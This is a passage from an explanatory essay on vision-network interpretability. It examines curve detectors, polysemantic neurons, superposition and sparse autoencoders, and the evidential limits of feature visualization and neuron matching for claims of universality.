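Discouraging selectivity did surprisingly little harm. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it raised test accuracy by over 2%. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, the researchers could reduce average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on accuracy. When they reduced it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, accuracy fell by about 2%. Encouraging selectivity significantly reduced accuracy in every network. The researchers also checked whether the networks had moved the selectivity from single neurons into combinations of neurons, but it had fallen there too, even when they searched for the most selective combinations.

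This does not show that networks can do without curve detectors, because a neuron can be selective for curves without being selective for any one class. Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most strongly contain clocks, but the neuron responds to the curve, and curves also occur in wheels, bowls and animals' backs. If a curve detector had an average activation of 1.2 on its best class and 1.0 on the others, its class selectivity index would be 0.2 / 2.2, or about 0.09, however sharply it distinguished curves from straight lines. A network could therefore have almost no class selectivity and still have a full set of curve detectors.

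Leavitt and Morcos recognize this difference, describing orientation selectivity as far less abstract than class selectivity. They cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing strongly orientation-selective neurons hurt accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones. If anything, that result suggests early vision detectors do matter. The direct test would be to repeat the class-selectivity experiment with a penalty on curve selectivity. The original experiment is still a reason for caution, because many researchers had treated class-selective neurons as an explanation of what a network was doing, and networks performed nearly as well without them.

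### Neurons nobody picked

Drawing neurons at random guards against cherry-picking. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) did this for nine image models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The models included GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), several residual networks and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They selected 84 units from each model, each time drawing a layer at random and then a random unit from that layer.

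They then tested whether people could predict what each unit responds to. A participant saw nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least. Two new photographs appeared between the two sets, and the participant had to pick the one that activates the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Thirty people did this for each unit, and over 1,900 people took part in all.

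When the reference images were photographs, participants were correct about 80% of the time for all nine models. Images made by feature visualization helped less. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs seemed to do slightly worse.

So randomly chosen units are far from meaningless to people. But participants could have scored 80% by fully understanding only 60% of the units and guessing on the rest. If they understood a share $u$ of the units, their score would be $u + (1-u)/2$, which is 80% when $u = 60\%$. They might equally have partly understood nearly every unit.

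The task was also as easy as the researchers could make it, because the two photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range. For two of the models, they tried less extreme photographs, starting with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores fell sharply, and with feature visualizations they fell almost to chance. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably easy to understand with less extreme photographs. By contrast, moderate activations of 3b:379 still mostly meant flatter or imperfect curves, although the curve detector study did not include the same test. On this evidence, the curve detectors are better understood than a typical unit.

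In most of the models, a unit's position in the network made little difference to how easy it was to interpret. In the two models trained on a much larger set of captioned images, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than early ones, which counts against the idea that early layers are always the clearest part of a network. However, Zimmermann and colleagues left out the very first convolutional layers, since researchers can read those filters directly, and from GoogLeNet they sampled only the outputs of its nine Inception blocks, which begin at mixed3a. A sample of 84 units spread over those blocks would most likely contain no curve detectors.

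The study measures how well people understand units, so it can show that the curve detectors are unusually clear, but not that they recur unusually often in other networks. The cost of human judges is also a limit. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000, and they released their data so that others could build automated measures.

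Software can already count matches across whole layers, though this has its own complications. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) compares the places in an image where a unit fires with the places where a second model finds a named concept. A unit matches the concept if the two regions' overlap is at least 4% of their combined area, a lenient standard. The 512 units of one network's last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. In results posted by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, only 13 of 96 first-layer units (14%) matched any concept, compared with 110 of 384 (29%) in a third layer.

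Researchers agree about the first layer most, yet this result, taken at face value, would make it the harder of the two to understand. The likely explanation is that the matching labels are words such as "sky", "veined" and "red", which describe a Gabor filter poorly. Olah's group had a similar complaint about automatic labelling in mixed3b, where one neuron was labelled a cat detector though it appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. Examining every unit avoids selection bias, but the result still depends on what the measure can detect.

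A much easier safeguard is to show units in numerical order. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) lists neurons 0 to 39 in its additional examples and says they "are not cherry picked". Its method describes each neuron with a logical combination of concepts. Neuron 3 fits auditoriums and theatres reasonably well. Neuron 4 responds to both columns and chandeliers, and the best three-concept description of neuron 5 is "slum or toilet or pantry", with an overlap of about 6%. A list like this gives a rather different impression of a network than a row of curve detectors does.

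Researchers can also choose units by their effect on the network and only then look at what they detect. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units* removes units one at a time and ranks them by how much each removal harms recognition of ski resorts. The four most important units detected things plainly relevant to ski resorts. The ranking did not depend on whether the units were easy to understand, but this example covers only one scene category.

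### What the curve detectors were chosen for

The group argues that selecting curve detectors did no harm to its purpose, which was to settle whether neurons in these networks track meaningful properties of images at all. Researchers disagreed about this, and curve detectors seemed a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than the edge detectors everyone accepted, artificial curves are easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input to trace every connection back to it. The group acknowledged that not every neuron is meaningful, and said that persuading sceptics that "at least curve detectors exist" would already be a substantial step forward.

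One example is enough to show that a hidden neuron can have a clear meaning, so it makes sense to pick the clearest case available. The complaint about cherry-picking therefore doesn't undermine the claim that such neurons exist. Similarly, a biologist can show that some fish breathe air without taking a random sample of fish.

Choosing neurons this way becomes a problem when the same neurons are used as evidence for universality. Curve detectors were good for persuading sceptics partly because they are simple and close to the input, and those qualities might also make them unusually likely to form in every image network. The high-low frequency detectors were a surprise, but the researchers still had to notice them and be able to describe them. The assumption that the studied neurons are typical is well supported in the first layer, where two familiar kinds of filter make up 85% of the neurons.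 In mixed3b, it rests mainly on one small family that researchers selected because it was easy to study.

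## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors each respond to one kind of feature, but many neurons in image networks respond to several unrelated ones. In mixed4e, a later layer of InceptionV1, one neuron fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to rule out that the neuron detects some subtle quality shared by cats and cars. The visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that unites them.

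A neuron like this is polysemantic. A neuron is not polysemantic just because it responds to images that look different. For example, InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to dog heads facing either left or right. The two views look quite different as patterns of pixels, but the neuron has one meaning because both are dog heads.

Neuroscientists have long studied something similar in brains, called mixed selectivity. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that theorists of the brain argue that mixed neurons make a population flexible and expressive, while interpretability researchers mostly regard them as an obstacle. For example, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings in a circuit, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

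Polysemantic neurons also make networks harder to compare. If each network mixes its features into neurons differently, two networks could share all their features but hardly any neurons.

### Why a network would mix its features

The layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads this car feature over a number of neurons that mainly seem to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so an inability to tell them apart cannot explain the mixing. The researchers explain it as a way to save space, which they call superposition. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

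A made-up example with two neurons and three features shows how this can work. Let $L$, $R$ and $C$ be 1 when a left-facing dog, a right-facing dog or a car is present, and 0 otherwise. The two neurons are

$$n_1 = L + C, \qquad n_2 = R + C$$

and the next layer can recover all three features by computing

$$\hat L = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2), \qquad \hat R = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - n_1), \qquad \hat C = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$$

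| In the image | $n_1,\ n_2$ | Next layer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| left-facing dog | 1, 0 | left-facing dog |
| right-facing dog | 0, 1 | right-facing dog |
| car | 1, 1 | car |
| two dogs facing opposite ways | 1, 1 | car (wrong) |

The scheme fails when two dogs face opposite ways in the same part of the image. If that rarely happens, the network loses little accuracy and gains a feature. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent and few occur together. The gain can be much larger in a big layer, because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

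Both neurons in the example respond to more than one thing. Someone who examined the layer one neuron at a time would report two polysemantic neurons and no car detector, even though the layer does represent cars.

### Two networks that agree and share no neurons

The problem for comparisons does not even require superposition, since the earlier rotation of curves and fur by 45 degrees is enough to cause it. Let network A have one neuron for curves, $f_1$, and one for fur, $f_2$, which vary independently and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Network B holds the rotated versions:

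$$g_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad g_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

(These are values before the ReLU step, which would cut off the negative part of $g_2$.) Each neuron of B also has variance $\sigma^2$, so the correlation between the curve neuron in A and the first neuron in B is

$$\mathrm{corr}(f_1, g_1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(f_1,\ (f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2\big)}{\sigma \cdot \sigma} = \frac{\sigma^2/\sqrt 2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71$$

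The correlations for the other three pairs have the same size, with a minus sign for $f_2$ and $g_2$. A researcher who requires a correlation of at least 0.8 will report that none of A's neurons has a counterpart in B. But $f_1 = (g_1+g_2)/\sqrt2$ and $f_2 = (g_1-g_2)/\sqrt2$, so B contains the same information as A, and its next layer can use curves as easily as A's can.

Lowering the threshold to 0.7 doesn't help, because every neuron in A then matches every neuron in B. The curve detector has two counterparts, both of which respond to fur as much as to curves. The correlations are accurate at either threshold, but the count is wrong because single neurons are the wrong unit for comparing these two networks.

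Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, give the general rule that if one network has a neuron for each feature and the other mixes $n$ features equally in each neuron, the highest possible correlation between neurons in the two networks is $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.5 for four. The correlation can also drop when both networks mix features to the same extent. If one network pairs features 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, a neuron in one shares at most one feature with any neuron in the other, so the highest possible correlation is 0.5.

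Li and colleagues found early signs of this in trained image networks. Groups of neurons in separately trained networks covered the same low-dimensional subspaces, but the individual neurons within those groups differed. A and B are the simplest case of that pattern.

However, mixing within a shared subspace can't explain all the disagreement between networks. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compares networks that have the same architecture and differ only in their starting weights. It measures whether groups of neurons span the same subspace, so A and B would count as identical. Even so, most convolutional layers showed low similarity.

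That result weighs against universality, though perhaps less than it seems, because comparing subspaces corrects for a rotation but not fully for superposition. Suppose another network stored the two dogs and the car as $L + C$ and $L + R$ instead of $L + C$ and $R + C$. It would represent the same three features, but no combination of $L + C$ and $R + C$ gives $L + R$, so the two networks would span different subspaces. Low similarity on this measure could mean that networks learn different features, or that they combine the same features differently.

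### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to get the features out of superposition first. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It approximates a layer's list of activations $x$ by

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of SAE feature $i$ on this input, and $b$ is a constant. In the usual design the strengths come from a single layer of weights followed by ReLU, so they are never negative:

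$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following sum small over a large collection of activations:

$$\Big\| x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \| d_i \|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each input from only a few of them. An SAE usually has several times as many directions as there are neurons, unlike methods that summarize many neurons with a few dimensions. Some researchers drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input, setting the rest to zero.

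In the example of the dogs and the car, a good SAE would learn three directions, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for the dogs and $(1,1)$ for the car. The SAE could represent a car image, which gives the activations $(1,1)$, as a left-facing dog plus a right-facing dog, but using the single car feature is sparser and so has a smaller penalty.

An SAE is useful if activations are sums of a few parts, each a single direction that varies only in strength. The features it finds can also depend on the number of directions and $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses, and on the random seed used in training.

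Longon and colleagues tested whether SAEs help compare networks by building small networks whose features they knew. Each network had to store 64 artificial features, each active 10% of the time, in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two networks of each size from different seeds and used the weights to identify which features each pair shared. The two networks in a pair arranged these shared features differently across their neurons. Almost every neuron's arrangement had a correlation below 0.5 with the most similar one in the other network.

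They then trained a separate SAE on each network and matched SAE features instead of neurons. Agreement rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and it came close to the maximum of 1 in the 32-neuron pair, where both networks represented nearly all 64 features. Agreement fell for the networks with 8 neurons, and the researchers suspect this is because the two had kept rather different features. They also ran the comparison with an untrained SAE on one side to check whether more dimensions and sparser activity are enough to raise the score.

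Scores also rose with linear regression, which predicts each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other. Regression can undo a rotation on its own. Its scores rose only when the researchers used SAE features of one network to predict plain neurons of the other, as one would expect if some features were in superposition.

These small networks suit SAEs unusually well because the researchers built the data by adding sparse features together. With real images, nobody knows the true features, so a higher score after applying SAEs is weaker evidence that the method has found them.

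### More curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied SAEs to the five early layers whose neurons Olah's group had categorized one by one. The SAEs had twice as many directions as neurons in the first layer and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. Gorton trained them on about 5 billion activations, with extra weight on strong ones, because most positions in a photograph show background and produce little activation.

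To save computing, Gorton trained on only part of mixed3a and mixed3b. InceptionV1 splits these layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and neurons of one kind tend to gather in one branch. *Branch Specialization* reports that all 30 curve-related neurons of mixed3b, including those for circles and spirals, are in the branch with 5×5 filters, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The odds of that happening by chance are below 1 in $10^{20}$. (The larger filters may be part of the reason, but the corresponding branch of mixed3a specializes in colour, so filter size can't be the whole reason.)

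Gorton then repeated the original team's drawn-curve experiment on SAE features instead of neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled the gaps in orientation between them. The network had represented the missing orientations in combinations of neurons that earlier work had not examined.

The SAEs also split the activity of some neurons into separate features. One neuron in mixed3b responds to boundaries, more strongly when there is fur on one side, and it split into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector. Neuron 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. Its activity split mainly into a curve detector for each orientation and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the remaining double curve detector was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a larger penalty $\lambda$. As the penalty grew,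 the double curve feature weakened and the two single curve features strengthened.

This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. Someone counting the features behind neuron 359 could get a different number at each setting, and nothing in the network determines which number is correct.

Gorton calls the work a very early report, and it gives examples from one network rather than a systematic survey. It does not show that the gap-filling curve detectors exist in AlexNet or a residual network, so finding them improves the account of InceptionV1 but does not add to the evidence for universality.

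Gorton also revised one assumption after the first publication. The choice to train on single branches rested on the idea that each feature would stay within one branch. SAEs trained on all of mixed3b showed that many features spread across branches. No feature was entirely in the 5×5 branch, and the most concentrated had about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were disproportionately common among these concentrated features. The best-studied family in the layer is therefore also one of the least scattered, which is another reason not to treat it as typical. (A feature can be confined to one branch and still be spread over many neurons within it, so this is only indirect evidence about how clean the neurons are.)

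### Many detectors or one continuous structure

SAEs still divide curves into separate features, one for each narrow range of orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that this division comes from the method. According to the paper, the network represents a curve's orientation as a single continuous quantity, which an SAE has to cover with many small pieces because it can only use separate directions. Nick Cammarata, who hand-sorted the images for neuron 3b:379, is a co-author of the paper.

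Their alternative, a block-sparse featurizer, groups directions into blocks:

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

Here $D_g$ is a block of several directions, $z_g$ is a list of coordinates within it, which may be positive or negative, and $S$ is the small set of blocks active on this input. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates indicate which version it is, for instance a curve that opens upward. The sparsity requirement limits only the number of active blocks, so using every direction in a block counts the same as using one.

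On InceptionV1, one block of 16 directions was active for curves of every orientation. To see how the block encodes orientation, the researchers drew a curve, rotated it through all angles $\theta$, and recorded the block's contribution $m(\theta)$. The contribution returns to its starting point after a full turn, so they could write it as a sum of waves:

$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big( u_\omega \cos \omega\theta + v_\omega \sin \omega\theta \big)$$

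The wave with $\omega = 1$ goes through one cycle per turn and distinguishes all orientations. The wave with $\omega = 2$ has the same value for a curve and that curve rotated by 180 degrees, and the wave with $\omega = 3$ repeats every 120 degrees. These three waves account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, 89% in total.

Any closed path can be written as a sum of waves, so the researchers checked that the higher-frequency ones were not just noise. They fed the block an artificial signal containing only the first wave and random noise of matching strength. With this signal, the second and third waves each accounted for about 0.04% of the variance, several hundred times less than in the real data.

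The researchers conclude that neurons and SAE features both give "a fractured view of a unified manifold" (a continuous curve or surface in activation space). They also use the second wave to explain the earlier observation that some curve neurons respond the same way after half a turn. This could be another explanation for double curve neurons. If neuron 359's two preferred orientations are opposite each other, it may be responding to the second wave rather than mixing two unrelated detectors. Gorton's experiment can't determine which explanation is right.

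The noise test does not rule out the simpler possibility that the curve detectors are entirely separate. As a curve rotates, the activity of a ring of separate, evenly spaced detectors, each responding to a limited range of orientations, also traces a closed path, typically with a strong first wave and weaker higher ones. The Fourier result is therefore compatible with the older picture of individual detectors. It may be best to treat the two accounts as descriptions of the same thing. The neuron description can't simply be mistaken, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and the handwritten circuit of curve neurons worked.

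Fel and colleagues are also testing their own method, in only one network, on a case they chose because they knew roughly what the answer should be. They found some support in another network, DINOv3, a recent image model trained without labels. Their blocks used two to four dimensions on average there, even when allowed 16, which suggests that many visual concepts need more than one direction. They do not claim that blocks are the right unit everywhere, and they suspect that applying them directly to language or video would be a mistake. If they are right, anyone comparing an image network with a language model would first have to find a unit that suits both.

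Blocks would matter for universality even if they were only a more convenient description. Suppose a second network also has ten evenly spaced curve detectors, but each prefers an orientation halfway between two of the first network's, so every neuron is 18 degrees from its nearest counterpart. Comparing individual neurons might find no matches if the criterion is strict, and would find ten if it is lenient. Comparing blocks could find one shared structure, which seems more accurate.

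### Which way the error runs

None of this weakens the evidence for curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, because a network with a clean curve neuron does represent curves. But failing to find such a neuron shows very little, since the network may represent curves in a combination of neurons. A search for matching neurons can therefore easily understate how much networks share.

The size of this error may vary with architecture. *Branch Specialization* suggests that in residual networks, the running total that each layer adds its output to may be unusually polysemantic. A feature with its own neuron in InceptionV1 could then be harder to find in a residual network that represents it just as well.

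Superposition may also vary with depth. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) says it seems prevalent in the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. He trained SAEs with 16 times as many features as neurons, allowing 32 features to be active at once. The 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c favoured animals in particular positions or facing a particular way, and those of mixed4d and mixed4e favoured features specific to dog breeds or other species. But the features were not confined to their branches. One animal feature in mixed4c that Bozoukov counts as specialized has only about 40% of its weight in the 5×5 branch. These are also examples from one network, not a full survey.

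However, Zimmermann and colleagues found that in most image models, people understood units about equally well at every depth. But their test may not detect polysemantic neurons. Someone who sees cats and cars among the reference images for the mixed4e neuron can correctly pick a new photograph of a cat without identifying a single thing that explains the neuron's response to both.

If clean neurons do become rarer with depth, the early vision evidence can't simply be extended to deeper layers. Researchers found the recurring families by looking at neurons one at a time. In layers with few clean neurons, they would find few families this way whether or not the networks had features in common. Longon and colleagues have some evidence that this method would miss many shared features. They trained identical networks on ImageNet from different seeds, and in the deep layers the networks' SAE features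 matched more closely than their neurons did.

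## Deciding whether two networks have the same feature

Sparse autoencoders can give researchers better units to compare than single neurons, but researchers still need a rule for when two features count as the same. In the best-known evidence for universality, Olah and colleagues placed pictures of what excites neurons in four networks side by side and judged by eye that the pictures showed the same thing. They do not report asking anyone unaware of the hypothesis to make the same judgement.

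For networks other than InceptionV1, the row of curve detectors shows results from only the first of the seven tests, feature visualization. The evidence for high-low frequency detectors is slightly better, because Schubert and colleagues also compared weights, which is part of the fifth test.

Olah's group believed from their first look at pictures of InceptionV1's curve family that they understood its basics, and months of closer study mostly confirmed that impression. They also think feature visualization and dataset examples together make quite a strong argument about a neuron, since the visualization shows what can make it fire and the examples show what does so in practice. A row of visualizations without dataset examples provides only the first kind of evidence.

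### What a matching picture leaves open

Let $c(x)$ measure how clear a curve an image patch contains and $u(x)$ how much fur it contains, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Now compare two made-up neurons:

$$a(x) = c(x), \qquad b(x) = \max\big(c(x),\; 0.8\,u(x)\big)$$

Both reach their maximum of 1 on a perfect curve, so a search for the image that activates each most can produce the same curve for both. But $b$ also reaches 0.8 on pure fur. Suppose 1% of patches contain a perfect curve, another 10% are pure fur, and the rest contain neither. Fur then accounts for 0.08 / (0.01 + 0.08), or 89%, of $b$'s total activation, even though the image found for $b$ shows a curve.

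In InceptionV1, the curve detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, but those in mixed3b do not. An image optimized to maximally excite a mixed3a neuron may not reveal this weaker response.

Researchers can partly guard against this by generating several images at once and rewarding differences between them. Olah's group did this for the curve neurons of InceptionV1, and every image still showed a curve, so those neurons probably don't respond strongly to anything else. The same check would probably reveal that $b$ responds to fur, provided the reward for variety outweighed a 20% loss of activation. But the essay doesn't mention running this check on the other networks in the row.

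Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved how little the best image can guarantee. They treat a neuron as a function $f$ from images to numbers between 0 and 1, and they assume that feature visualization works perfectly. It finds the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and the two activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Someone then has to use this information to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$. Guessing the midpoint every time is never wrong by more than half the range:

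$$\left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\max}+f_{\min}}{2} \right| \;\le\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

The theorem is that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any neuron and any prediction rule, there is another function with the same best and worst images, and the same activations on them, for which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least half the range. This is true even if we know that $f$ comes from a trained neural network, or that it is piecewise linear, as the functions computed by ReLU networks are. We can't even be certain whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

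The exceptions include constant functions and linear functions of a single input, which are predictable. One can also answer the easier question of whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom if $f$ is known to change slowly enough from one image to the next. That assumption would be hard to rely on for curve detectors because they are so brittle.

So two neurons can have identical pictures and still behave very differently on most images. This worst-case result proves that the other function exists, but not that training ever produces it, and neurons like $b$ may be rare.

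To find out whether ordinary networks have a problem in practice, Geirhos and colleagues ran a check on InceptionV1. They used the units in the last layer, each of which stands for one class of object. If the picture for the cat unit really shows what the network looks for in cats, then feeding that picture into the network should activate roughly the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. They measured this in each layer with a rank correlation $s$, which compares the order of two lists of activations, and rescaled the result so that

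$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{picture, same class}} - s_{\text{different classes}}}{s_{\text{same class}} - s_{\text{different classes}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{same class}}$ compares two photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{different classes}}$ compares photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{picture, same class}}$ compares the visualization with photographs of its own class. For a visualization of the cat class, a score of 1 means it resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of airplanes do. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

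The check used last-layer units, so it does not directly test curve detectors. An optimizer has to work back through the entire network to draw a picture for the cat unit, but through only a few layers for a neuron in mixed3b. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in its low-level details. They are more concerned about the mismatch in middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects. Their result is therefore a better reason to distrust pictures of deep units than pictures of early ones.

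They also showed that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualizations almost at will while barely affecting how it handles ordinary images. Nobody suspects that AlexNet was altered this way, but the result shows that a feature visualization may not reflect how a network handles ordinary images. They recommend using feature visualization to come up with hypotheses, not to confirm them. By that standard, the rows of pictures in the 2020 essay can suggest universality but not prove it.

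### What people can predict from the pictures

Another way to judge feature visualizations is to measure how much they help people predict a unit's behaviour. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports two laboratory experiments that did this for InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN). The task was much like the one that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later used on nine models, in which people see the images that excite a unit most and least, then choose between two new photographs.

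The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with such networks, and covered 45 units. They were right 82% of the time when shown nine feature visualizations at each extreme. When shown nine photographs at each extreme instead, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that the visualizations did worse.

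The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 units. Participants with no experience of neural networks did about as well as the experts. When people saw only one strongly activating image, rather than several, scores fell to about 65% for a visualization and 73% for a photograph. Publications often show a single visualization for each neuron, so this result is a reason to be cautious about judging features from rows of such pictures.

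The researchers also compared randomly drawn units with units that they or Olah's group had chosen for being easy to interpret. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.59 for photographs and p = 0.18 for visualizations). The researchers concluded that hand-picking is a minor concern. But the evidence for that is fairly weak, because only nine of the 45 units were hand-picked and only ten people took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

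The two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, so a person could choose correctly by noticing that the unit had something to do with dogs, without knowing whether it responds to eyes, fur or whole heads. A photograph of a dog shows all three together, whereas feature visualization is supposed to be good at separating them.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this supposed advantage. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a 90 by 90 pixel square in each. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it reduced it least in the other. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The experiment used 18 units from nine layers of InceptionV1, with 50 online participants for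 each kind of reference image. The two lead researchers also did every trial.

| Reference images | Correct answers by online participants |
|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| feature visualizations | 67% |
| photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Visualizations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Simple strategies that ignored the unit did almost as well. Choosing the copy where the square hides less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy where it hides the less varied region. The researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness does not explain the participants' low scores.

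This result is compatible with the causal claim about feature visualization. The curve in the picture does make the neuron fire, but knowing this did not help people much when they had to decide which part of a real photograph made it fire. The covered squares had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always isolate the relevant detail. Some units were also much easier than others.

None of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b could have been among the 18 units, because Zimmermann and colleagues sampled only two of the parallel branches in each layer, and neither was the 5×5 branch that contains all of mixed3b's curve-related neurons. Pictures of curve detectors may well be more informative than average. More importantly, both studies tested whether people could understand one unit in one network. Borowski and colleagues caution that their task cannot show whether visualizations help people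 compare different networks, as readers must do with the rows of pictures.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could mix pictures of supposed curve detectors from several networks with pictures of other neurons, including some from untrained networks as a control, and ask people who don't know the hypothesis to sort them.

### Matching neurons by their responses

Software can compare neurons without any pictures by running the same photographs through both networks and correlating the activations:

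$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_i - \mu_i)(Y_j - \nu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\tau_j}$$

$X_i$ and $Y_j$ are the activations of neuron $i$ in one network and neuron $j$ in the other, $\mu_i$ and $\nu_j$ are their averages, and $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_j$ are their standard deviations. The best match for neuron $i$ is the neuron $j$ that has the highest correlation with it.

In 2015, Li and colleagues compared neurons across four versions of AlexNet that differed only in their random seed. They removed the original's division into two branches so that any grouping of neurons would arise from training. The four networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers ran the ImageNet validation photographs through all four, then used two methods to pair neurons in the same layer of two networks. The looser method let several neurons share a partner, while the stricter one gave each neuron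 its own partner.

In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1, and correlations fell steadily down the ranking to about 0.3. For most neurons, especially the well-matched ones, the two ways of pairing gave the same partner. Where they differed, the stricter pairing often gave a much worse match. The researchers suggest that one network might use six filters for faces where another uses five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Average agreement was highest in the first layer, lowest in the fourth, and higher again in the fifth. In all five convolutional layers, some neurons had near-perfect counterparts and others had no good single counterpart.

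The range of matches is as informative as the best ones. Li and colleagues showed both the top eight and the bottom eight pairs from each layer. If they had shown only the top eight, readers would have seen near-perfect agreement and might have concluded that the networks were practically the same. They also chose the pairs by score before looking at the pictures, which leaves much less room for wishful thinking than choosing them by eye.

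A high correlation still does not establish that two neurons detect the same thing. Take the fur-texture and dog-body detectors that Olah and colleagues gave as an example. Suppose that 10% of photographs contain a dog with fur, another 2% contain fur without a dog, and each detector is simply on or off. The correlation between them is then

$$r = \frac{0.10 - 0.10 \times 0.12}{\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90}\;\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88}} \approx 0.90$$

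If a dog detector in one network and a fur detector in another have highly correlated activations, many researchers would call them a match. But the correlation depends on the photographs as well as on the neurons. With equal numbers of furry dogs, hairless dogs, cats and teapots, the same two detectors would have a correlation of zero. This mistake is easy to make with ImageNet, because it has about a hundred breeds of dog, and dogs and fur rarely appear separately.

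Li and colleagues also checked whether correlation was too simple a statistic. They repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one activation reduces uncertainty about the other, even if the relation is not linear. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. But mutual information cannot distinguish a fur detector from a dog detector either, because the two are statistically related in those photographs.

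Correlation between single neurons can also understate how much two networks share. In the earlier example, the two networks mixed curves and fur differently, so the correlation between their neurons reached only 0.71, although the networks contained exactly the same information.

The scores also need a baseline. Picking the best of 480 unrelated neurons gives a correlation of about 0.3 by chance with 100 photographs, but only about 0.01 with 50,000 independent ones. Unrelated filters may also correlate because they all respond more to busy, high-contrast patches than to blank sky, and a larger sample does not remove this effect. The best way to measure it is to match the same trained network against an untrained one. If the trained network's neurons typically had best matches of 0.3 there too, a correlation of 0.3 between two trained networks would not be evidence of a shared feature.

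### Comparing whole layers

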